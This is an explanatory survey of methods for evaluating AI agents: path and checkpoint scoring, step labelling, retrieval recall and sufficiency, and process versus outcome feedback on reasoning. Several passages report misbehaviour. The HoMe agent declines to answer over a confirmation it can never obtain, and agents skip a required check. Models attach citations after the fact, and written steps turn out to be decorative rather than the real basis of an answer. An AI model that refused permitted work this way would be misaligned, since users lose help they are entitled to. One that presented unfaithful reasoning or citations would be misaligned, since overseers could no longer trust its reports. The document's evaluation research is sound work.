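Scoring a run against a single reference treats one route through the task as the only correct one. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a way to reward models while training them to use tools, lists several valid variations, such as carrying out independent steps in another order or using a different tool that does the same job. *EnvFactory* (2026) adds that arguments, such as a limit on the number of search results, can also vary. The problem affects training as well as testing. In *TIER*'s experiments, rewards that compared a run with one reference broke down on tasks that combined many calls, because they penalised valid alternatives.

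Anthropic prefers grading outcomes over paths, but grading only the outcome wouldn't show that an agent skipped an identity check. Evaluators who still want to check the path need a more flexible reference.

One option is to accept several paths. *DetourBench* (2026) describes a 2025 method called CORE, in which people verify a set of acceptable paths and encode them as an automaton, a map of states that specifies which calls may come next. For the refund task, the map could allow the order lookup and the policy search in either order before the eligibility check. CORE also scores efficiency. It finds the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the agent's, then divides that path's length by the length of the agent's path. *DetourBench* objects that this changes the standard from run to run. If the acceptable paths have six and eight calls, an agent that makes seven calls scores 6/7,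 but one that makes eight scores 1. Writing the paths by hand also takes work, which AgentLens reduces by merging references from many successful runs.

Required checkpoints avoid the need to list whole paths. The evaluator specifies which steps must happen and which must come before others. For the refund task, all six steps are required, with these constraints:

```
verify       before  refund
order        before  eligibility
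policy       before  eligibility
eligibility  before  refund
refund       before  reply
```

The run that read the policy first now passes. The run that paid first breaks two constraints, and the run that skipped the eligibility check fails because that step is required. A repeated lookup has no effect.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates such a graph automatically. A language model drafts several plans for the task. Code discards any plan that names a nonexistent tool or contains circular constraints, then keeps the checkpoints that appear in a majority of the remaining plans. The graph also lists forbidden operations. During a run, a call can complete a checkpoint only after the agent has completed the ones before it. Code scores the run first, then LLM judges review weak or unclear stages.

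With this method, the scores of four models on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, were further apart than when a judge scored each trajectory as a whole. Shi and colleagues' measure of separation rose from 0.027 to 0.050, but wider separation doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate. The majority rule also has a weakness, because if most drafts omit the eligibility check, the graph won't require it.

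The narrowest remedy is a rule that forbids one dangerous ordering, such as "no refund before a successful eligibility check on the same order". LangChain suggests strict matching to ensure that an agent looks up a policy before it authorises something, but strict matching would also reject a harmless extra lookup. A rule about the two calls would check only their order. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers write such rules in plain language. The example in its *Evaluation Criteria* documentation requires the agent to call a geocoding tool before a weather tool. An LLM judge answers several times whether the agent followed the rule, and the majority decides, although code could check this particular rule by comparing the positions of the two calls in the log.

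Flynt also specifies constraints instead of paths. The software drafts them from an observed run, and a reviewer corrects the draft before anyone uses it for scoring. The reviewer has to notice any mandatory check that the observed run left out.

A judge can also decide which deviations are acceptable. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge receives a reference and instructions to treat it as one possible path, accept other valid tools and orderings, and penalise missing required steps. This is the most flexible remedy, but the judge has to work out which steps were required.

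### Correct answers with the wrong set of tools

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scored tool calls and final answers on the same tasks. The benchmark has 1,228 tools and 5,670 queries in ten domains, including travel, finance and music. Most tasks need between three and ten calls. Tasks with independent calls come in a simple version, which states what the user wants, and a hard version, which only implies it, for example by asking for hotels "with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. In other tasks, the calls form a chain, and later calls need the output of earlier ones.

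Exact match in this benchmark compares only the names of the tools, not their arguments. A judge model separately compares the final answer with a reference answer. The table shows four of the ten models tested, all from 2025:

| Model | Hard independent tasks: exact match | Hard independent tasks: correct answer | Chained tasks: exact match | Chained tasks: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
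| GPT-5 mini | 15.5% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4% | 38.7% | 53.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude 4 | 44.5% | 51.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 47.9% | 82.4% | 79.1% |

On the hard independent tasks, all ten models gave correct answers more often than they chose exactly the expected tools. For GPT-5 mini, the gap means that it answered at least 22.5% of the tasks correctly with a different set of tools, which is more than half of its correct answers.

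This doesn't measure how often the model made a mistake and still answered correctly. A single unnecessary call breaks an exact match, and some of the differences may have been valid alternatives, although He and colleagues removed duplicate tools to limit this. The model may also have answered from memory, as happened even after wrong tool calls in earlier research they cite.

On chained tasks, by contrast, six of the ten models scored lower on answers than on exact match. All ten again scored higher on answers in the simple versions of the independent tasks, so hard wording alone doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a wrong call in a chain deprives later calls of the input they need. The refund task is partly a chain. The payment needs an order number from the lookup but nothing from the eligibility check, so an agent can skip that check and still complete the refund.

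Better tool choice doesn't guarantee better answers either. He and colleagues also ran Claude 4 in a loop where it saw the result of each call before choosing the next. On hard independent tasks, its exact-match score rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its answer accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%.

The main results come from a setting unlike most deployed agents. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that models on the benchmark mostly have to predict all the calls at once, with every tool's description already in the prompt. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice an error and try again, so the gap may be a different size for such agents.

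### Labelling every step by hand

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label steps directly, without requiring a match to a reference path. A step here is one message from the agent, which may contain a tool call. Each step receives one of three labels:

- **+1 (effective):** the step is correct and clearly advances the task, or it corrects an earlier error.
- **0 (neutral):** the step is reasonable but makes little or no difference to progress.
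- **−1 (harmful):** the step is wrong or counterproductive, for example because it misreads a tool result, invents evidence or breaks a policy.

The neutral label is for exploration. An agent often doesn't know which web page is available or what a search will return until it tries. If a reasonable attempt to open a page fails because the page is down, labeling the call harmful would penalize the agent for exploring, and labeling it effective would credit the agent with progress it didn't make. Repeating the same failed action without changing anything is harmful. The second order lookup in the refund run would probably be neutral, whereas one-to-one precision counts it as an error.

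Once a step is harmful, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, the lookup, eligibility check, refund and reply all get −1, even if the agent makes no other mistakes. The policy search can still get +1 because it doesn't depend on the order. Since one mistake can produce four harmful labels, the number of harmful labels measures how far errors spread, not how many separate errors the agent made.

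These labels apply only to steps the agent took. If it skips the eligibility check, there is no message to mark as harmful, so the annotator has to notice the omission when the agent issues a refund that the policy didn't yet allow.

The benchmark contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. The trajectories come from five models working on 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Two people labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, then settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 trajectories without suggestions. This group's labels matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

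Successful runs contained harmful steps in all four sets of tasks:

| Source of tasks | Harmful steps in successful runs | Harmful steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA (web research) | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL (tool calling) | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

These percentages are shares of steps, not runs, so a few successful runs with long chains of carried-over errors could produce the same percentage as many runs with one error each.

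An agent can have a high share of effective steps and still perform poorly. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make more errors. For this reason, Fan and colleagues also look at where the first error occurs. In τ²-bench, it tended to come late in the run, often when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. In HotpotQA and GAIA, it was often in the first step.

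Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, gave the same label as the annotators on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The strongest closed and open models both gave too many +1 labels and had the most difficulty with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later in the run.

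Step labels can still help to choose between attempts at a task. On GAIA questions with eight attempts each, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded. When it also used its own step labels to choose among the attempts it judged successful, the figure rose to 64.2%. Without the carry-over rule, it fell to 50.9%. The same model without extended reasoning, a weaker judge, did slightly better without the rule. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the gain from step labels is about four questions.

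## Measuring retrieval separately from the answer

A retrieval call can have valid arguments, finish without an error and still return nothing useful. When the refund agent looks for the policy, it sends a query such as "refund damaged item" to a retriever, a program that ranks the shop's help documents by how well they match the query and returns the top few. The model then writes an answer after reading those documents. Even if they are all about delivery times, the agent may correctly tell the customer that she has 30 days to claim a refund. An evaluation that scores only the answer would count this as a success, even though the search failed.

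### Recall, precision and sufficiency

Recall at k and precision at k compare the first k documents with a list of the relevant ones, which someone has to label in advance:

```
recall@k    = relevant documents in the first k / all relevant documents
precision@k = relevant documents in the first k / k
```

Suppose the shop has two relevant pages, the rule on damaged goods and a list of exceptions, and the search returns five documents that include only the rule. Recall at 5 is 1/2 and precision at 5 is 1/5. Returning more documents never lowers recall, so a system can reach perfect recall by returning every document. Flynt reports that the memory systems in one benchmark had a recall of 1.0 but an average precision of 0.05 to 0.08. Irrelevant results don't always do much harm. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small model answered 74.7% of questions correctly when it received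 only the fact it needed, and 73.7% when it also received nine irrelevant ones.

Half of the relevant documents may contain everything the agent needs, or they may lack the one fact that determines the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

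The text can be sufficient without being true. An outdated policy page with a 14-day limit would be sufficient for the refund question because it allows a definite answer, even if a wrong one.

To see whether a model could apply this definition, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels, while a program that searched the text for the reference answer agreed with 81%. The model's check doesn't require a reference answer or a list of relevant documents, so developers can run it on live traffic, where they usually have neither.

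### Grounded answers and correct answers

Groundedness measures whether the retrieved text supports the agent's answer, and correctness measures whether the answer is right. If the search returns the outdated page and the agent tells the customer she has 14 days, its answer is grounded but incorrect. If the search returns only delivery pages and the agent says 30 days, its answer is correct but ungrounded.

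A groundedness check needs the retrieved text as well as the answer. In an Arize demonstration with a film-recommendation agent, a judge given only the question and the final answer passed every test case, including answers with facts that no tool had produced.

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about long conversations, scoring whether each answer was supported by the conversations and whether it was correct. A judge model checked every factual claim against the original conversations, without access to the reference answers. For SimpleMem, one of the four systems, the conversations fully supported 82.3% of answers, but only 73.6% were both fully supported and correct. The other 8.7% were fully supported but wrong, which can happen when every statement in an answer is supported but none of them answers the question.

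### Four cases and their arithmetic

Combining sufficiency with correctness gives four possible results for the refund agent's policy search:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient evidence** | It finds the 30-day rule and applies it | It finds the rule but miscounts the days since delivery |
| **Insufficient evidence** | It finds only delivery pages and assumes 30 days | It finds only delivery pages and assumes seven days |

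A test of the answer adds up the left-hand column and can't distinguish its two cells. Let s be the share of questions for which retrieval supplies sufficient evidence, a the accuracy on those questions, and b the accuracy on the rest:

```
accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b
```

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time with sufficient evidence and 60% of the time without it. If retrieval succeeds on 90% of questions, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 87%. If retrieval success then falls to 60%, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 78%. Retrieval has lost 30 points and the answer score only nine. For every 100 questions, the four cases change as follows:

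| Case | Retrieval succeeds on 90 | Retrieval succeeds on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence, right answer | 81 | 54 |
| Sufficient evidence, wrong answer | 9 | 6 |
| Insufficient evidence, right answer | 6 | 24 |
| Insufficient evidence, wrong answer | 4 | 16 |
| All right answers | 87 | 78 |

The number of right answers without evidence has quadrupled. They made up 7% of all right answers before the decline and 31% after it.

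Suppose retrieval finds the needed evidence for a share s of questions, and the model's accuracy is a with that evidence and b without it. A change in s then changes overall accuracy by that change multiplied by a − b, so the effect shrinks as the model gets better at answering without evidence. For example, if a is 90% and s falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy falls from 81% to 54% when the model can never answer without evidence, but only from 89.5% to 88% when it is right 85% of the time without it.

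This calculation assumes that a and b don't change when retrieval gets worse, which may not be true. Suppose the retriever starts missing pages that the shop added last week. The model can't have learned their contents in training, so it could answer those questions far less accurately than it usually does without evidence.

### How an answer can be right without support

Joren and colleagues estimated b for several models from 2024 on three sets of questions. The strongest models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient. To find out why, they read examples of these correct answers. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance. In others, the text contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role an actress had played in a television series, and the text named the actress but not the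 role. A few cases were labelling errors.

Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these answers. It can't explain all of them, because models still gave right answers from insufficient text after the researchers excluded questions the models could answer with no text.

Models vary widely in how much they know before retrieval. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gave two models 3,869 test questions with no retrieval, and DeepSeek answered 36.7% exactly right and Qwen3-32B 18.6%. The paper then used Qwen3-32B to write the answers in its search experiments, because DeepSeek's prior knowledge would have been indistinguishable from better searching. Other researchers instead exclude questions that models can already answer, as AgentBoard did. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions for this reason.

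A run without retrieval is an easy way to estimate b, but documents that don't contain the answer can still change the model's behaviour. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with them, and some of the extra answers were wrong. Searching can even lead to a lower score than guessing. In Flynt's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say whether an expected record, such as a report on an incident, existed in a company's files. It scored 0.487 without access to the files, which is about chance, and 0.359 when it could search them. The test had only 39 such questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

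An agent can also fail at one search and succeed at the next. For example, the refund agent's first query might return delivery pages, and its rephrased query might find the rule. One of the two searches failed, but the agent had sufficient evidence over the whole trace. A developer who scores only the first search would put this run in the "insufficient evidence, right answer" cell, even though the evidence fully supported the answer.

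However, searching again often fails to make up for a poor first search. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and resubmitting an earlier one, whichever retriever they use. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), where agents look for the papers that inspired a piece of research, the first search returned about two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent ever saw. Half of the papers it should have found never appeared in any search.

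### Citations added after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation doesn't establish whether an answer came from the retrieved text. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document to produce it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer from memory, then cite any page that supports it. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and checking the page would not reveal the problem.

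To test for this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different document and ran the question again. Among the runs where the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

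These figures need a control, because the model might have cited some of the documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. For documents the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the control rate was 100% if any citation counted, so a high rate there can't show that the copied words had an effect. For relevant documents it hadn't cited, the control rate was zero. Copying in four words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but moved its citation from the article about Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon.

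Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The test could have detected a change of about seven points. However, it gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, so their citations might differ in normal use.

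Both experiments show that a model may choose citations by matching words, but they don't prove that it answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead be obeying an instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains the words. A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for a faithful citation, but their experiment doesn't test it.

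### How well retrieval scores predict the answer

Retrieval scores predict accuracy well when a model can't know the answers in advance. The questions in *What Should an Agent Remember?* were impossible to answer without stored facts, and the model scored 0% when it had none. With a limited memory, the agent recalled the right fact for 47.3% of questions and answered 36.3% correctly. When the model received the right fact, its accuracy was between 70.7% and 74.7% across the conditions tested, so overall accuracy was roughly recall multiplied by a constant.

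Search agents are harder to study because they write their own queries, and on the live web nobody knows which pages they should have found. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult questions. People verified the documents that support each answer, an average of 6.1 per question. Researchers can then change either the retriever or the agent while keeping the other the same.

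Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older retriever that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares texts by meaning. Recall here is the share of supporting documents that the agent found over its whole run:

| Agent | Recall, BM25 | Accuracy, BM25 | Recall, Qwen3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 55.9% | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 56.6% | 49.3% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
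| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 50.8% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 35.4% |

Better retrieval raised accuracy for every agent, by about 0.7 to 1 point for each point of recall. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its low scores came mainly from failing to find the documents.

The table also shows that a single search found far fewer of the supporting documents than a whole run. With the full question as its query, the Qwen3 retriever returned 14.5% of them in its first five results. GPT-5, using the same retriever about 22 times per question, found 79.0%. A recall score for one search would have badly underestimated the evidence GPT-5 had when it answered.

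In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu, Mao and Chua (2026) ran six newer models on the same questions, all with the Qwen3 retriever. They measured each agent's recall of the "gold" documents, which are sufficient to derive the answer. Average recall ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. Since the retriever was the same, the difference came from the agents' queries, so recall reflects both the agent and the retriever.

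Across the six agents, the correlation between accuracy and recall of supporting documents was 0.99, while the amount of text an agent accumulated had almost no relation to accuracy. Six agents are too few to be strong evidence, so the researchers also compared agents on the same question. On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others didn't, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. With these values for a and b, a 30-point fall in retrieval success would lower accuracy by about 21 points, instead of the nine points in the refund example. Some of the difference between the two groups may not be due to the documents, because better agents also tend to search better. But controlling for recall removed 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over the weakest one.

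Even with such a strong relationship, two agents with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 69.2% and 68.6% of the questions correctly. In most of its errors, DeepSeek had never found a gold document, whereas Kimi had found one in 52% of its errors. A better search would therefore help DeepSeek more. Kimi's failures included runs that ended without an answer and answers that differed from the reference mainly in formatting. *HoMe* (2026), which tuned a memory system for assistants, describes another kind of failure after successful retrieval. Its agent read the right note but declined to answer because it required a confirmation that the memory would never contain.

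Recall is a less useful measure when an agent can see a document in its search results without reading it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied two agents whose searches returned only titles and short previews, so they had to open a page to read more. Each conversation already contained a wrong answer that the agent had to correct. Listing 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points, but the agents opened gold pages no more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from −5 to +6 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest gain.

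In a smaller follow-up with about 25 questions per agent, Pagadala and colleagues put a gold page at the top of the first results, yet the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage straight into the model's input, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an uninformative passage. Even with the decisive passage from the start, Nemotron often kept searching, and in 19 of 51 runs it used up its 20 rounds without returning an answer. For agents like these, developers need to score the text that reached the model as well as the list of results.

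Retrieval can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 252 questions about images, with and without search tools. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers but introduced 28 new errors. The overall score rose by about two percentage points, even though the result changed on 61 questions.

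## Measuring reasoning steps

If the refund agent writes down its eligibility check, an evaluator can score that reasoning line by line. It might read:

```
a. The headphones arrived nine days ago.
b. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods for 30 days.
c. Nine is less than 30, so the customer qualifies.
```

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. An evaluator can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones (validity), whether it is true (factual accuracy) and whether it helps reach the answer (contribution). A line can pass one check and fail another. If the agent had read an outdated policy and written "14 days" in line b, that line would be false, but the correct conclusion would still follow from it. A line saying that the headphones cost $60 would be true but wouldn't help decide whether the customer qualifies.

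Benchmarks differ on what counts as a bad step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) accepts an unsupported but plausible claim unless it is false. PRMBench, which *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses to test models as checkers, also treats redundant steps as flaws. For tool-using agents, *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the efficiency of every turn separately from task success.

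Steps after an error are especially hard to score. Suppose a solution gives x = 2 when x is 3, then doubles it to get 4. The doubling is valid, but its result is wrong. ProcessBench avoids the problem by labelling only the first error, whereas AgentProcessBench carries the harmful label forward to later steps.

### Process and outcome feedback

Interest in scoring steps grew out of the question of whether to train a model with feedback on its final answer (outcome feedback) or on each step (process feedback). Blog posts were already using these terms when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers.

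For process feedback, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they had the same base model generate 96 solutions per problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each model made 96 attempts at a problem and gave its most common answer. Annotators then looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

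| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a reasoning mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models would score about the same on a test of final answers, but the outcome-trained model reached correct answers through faulty reasoning almost twice as often. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the other when counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting mistakes that either marked.

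One of the flawed solutions was for a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task was to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

A model can still learn something about steps from outcome data. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. When the outcome-trained solver learned from this reward model's scores instead of directly from final answers, its rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, a reward model chose among the solver's attempts. Uesato and colleagues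 caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) collected far more step feedback than earlier work, and on harder problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from MATH. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

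They used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one doubtful step can greatly lower it. For example, steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.405. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model using only final answers. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions from the same generator, which was based on GPT-4.

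The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process feedback again produced better results.

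In the 2022 experiment, step feedback barely improved final answers. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to scale, since the earlier process reward model was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. Their own results suggest that a little process feedback works about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and that more of it works better. But they judged every selected solution by its final answer alone, so the 78.2% result shows that step labels help find right answers without establishing that the selected solutions were sound.

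### Right answers through wrong steps

ProcessBench measured how often correct answers come with wrong steps on problems of increasing difficulty. Zheng and colleagues had annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training examine 3,400 solutions from 12 open models. Three annotators had to agree on the first error, or that there was none. If no three agreed even after five had examined a solution, the researchers discarded it, which happened about 30% of the time.

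| Problems | Level | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

The rate rose as difficulty increased for every model. However, these are Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, and the discarded solutions may have included many of the hardest cases, so the percentages don't apply to current models.

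Two models with similar final-answer scores can also differ in how often their reasoning is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with olympiad mathematics experience to check the proofs behind correct answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof as well reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. *IMProofBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between final-answer scores and human grades for proofs on 40 research-level questions, so final answers are a useful but rough guide to the quality of the proofs.

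Yeadon and colleagues studied stronger models and also assessed whether each error mattered. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. Eight occurred in exploratory passages or were later repaired by the model, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the result.

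One of the two serious errors came in a question about how fitting a mute to the bridge changes a violin's resonance frequency. The model reasoned that an amplitude would go down, and answered "down". The answer was correct only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. A step score that only counts errors would be the same for this solution as for one where the model made a slip and then corrected it.

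The labels are uncertain as well. In 79.3% of cases, human annotators and a pair of debating language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

### Two errors that cancel

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulates a support desk where some refunds carry a restocking fee. Suppose a customer at a similar desk returns an $80 speaker, and the current policy deducts 25%. The agent takes the price from an old catalogue and the fee from an old policy:

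```
          correct              agent
price     $80                  $75    (wrong)
fee       25%                  20%    (wrong)
refund    80 × 0.75 = $60      75 × 0.80 = $60
```

The customer receives the right amount, so a check of the payment passes. The multiplication is also valid given the agent's two numbers. To find the errors, an evaluator has to compare the price and the fee with the shop's current records. An evaluator who labels only the first error will mark the price but not the fee.

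Fixing only the price error would make the outcome worse. With the old fee, the agent would refund 80 × 0.80, or $64. Its outcome score would fall even though it makes one mistake instead of two, and a developer who watched only that score might undo the fix.

Yeadon and colleagues found a similar case in a real physics solution. The model introduced the same extra factor, either 1 or −1, in both halves of a calculation. The two copies multiplied to 1, so the final expression did not change.

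### Automatic checks of reasoning

Researchers also use ProcessBench to test automatic checkers. A checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, scored 87.9. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 85.2 for a four-billion-parameter checker, higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7.

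Giving a checker the correct answer makes it appear better at finding errors, but doesn't help it find errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as checkers, with and without the reference answer. With it, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. For flawed solutions with correct answers, the rate changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). A checker can detect a wrong answer by comparing it with the reference, but that comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that left the answer correct.

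The checkers also relied too heavily on the supplied answer. When seven of them received a solution's own wrong answer as the "known correct" one, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 points lower than when they received the true answer, and they did worse than with no answer. This matters for any team that gives its judge an answer key, because Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed to be wrong or physically defective.

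### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A chain-of-thought score measures only the text a model writes. Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this text needn't represent the model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the neural network. A model might reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it, or write a step that doesn't affect its answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by altering individual steps. They made small changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, because a step can seem unimportant when the earlier ones already contain what the model needs. The score for a step is the average of the two effects:

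```
score = ( |P(1,1) − P(1,0)| + |P(0,1) − P(0,0)| ) / 2
```

P is the probability of the original answer. The first number in brackets is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second number shows the same for the step under test. If altering that step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.30 when they are altered, the score is 0.06.

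Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B, another model they tested, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers changed the numbers that came before a correct self-check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

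A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored a step, because other steps may contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing or deleting a single step rarely mattered, and attributed this to redundancy. The task's structure also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced selected steps with text from other problems. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on one another, fell by 8.8 points.

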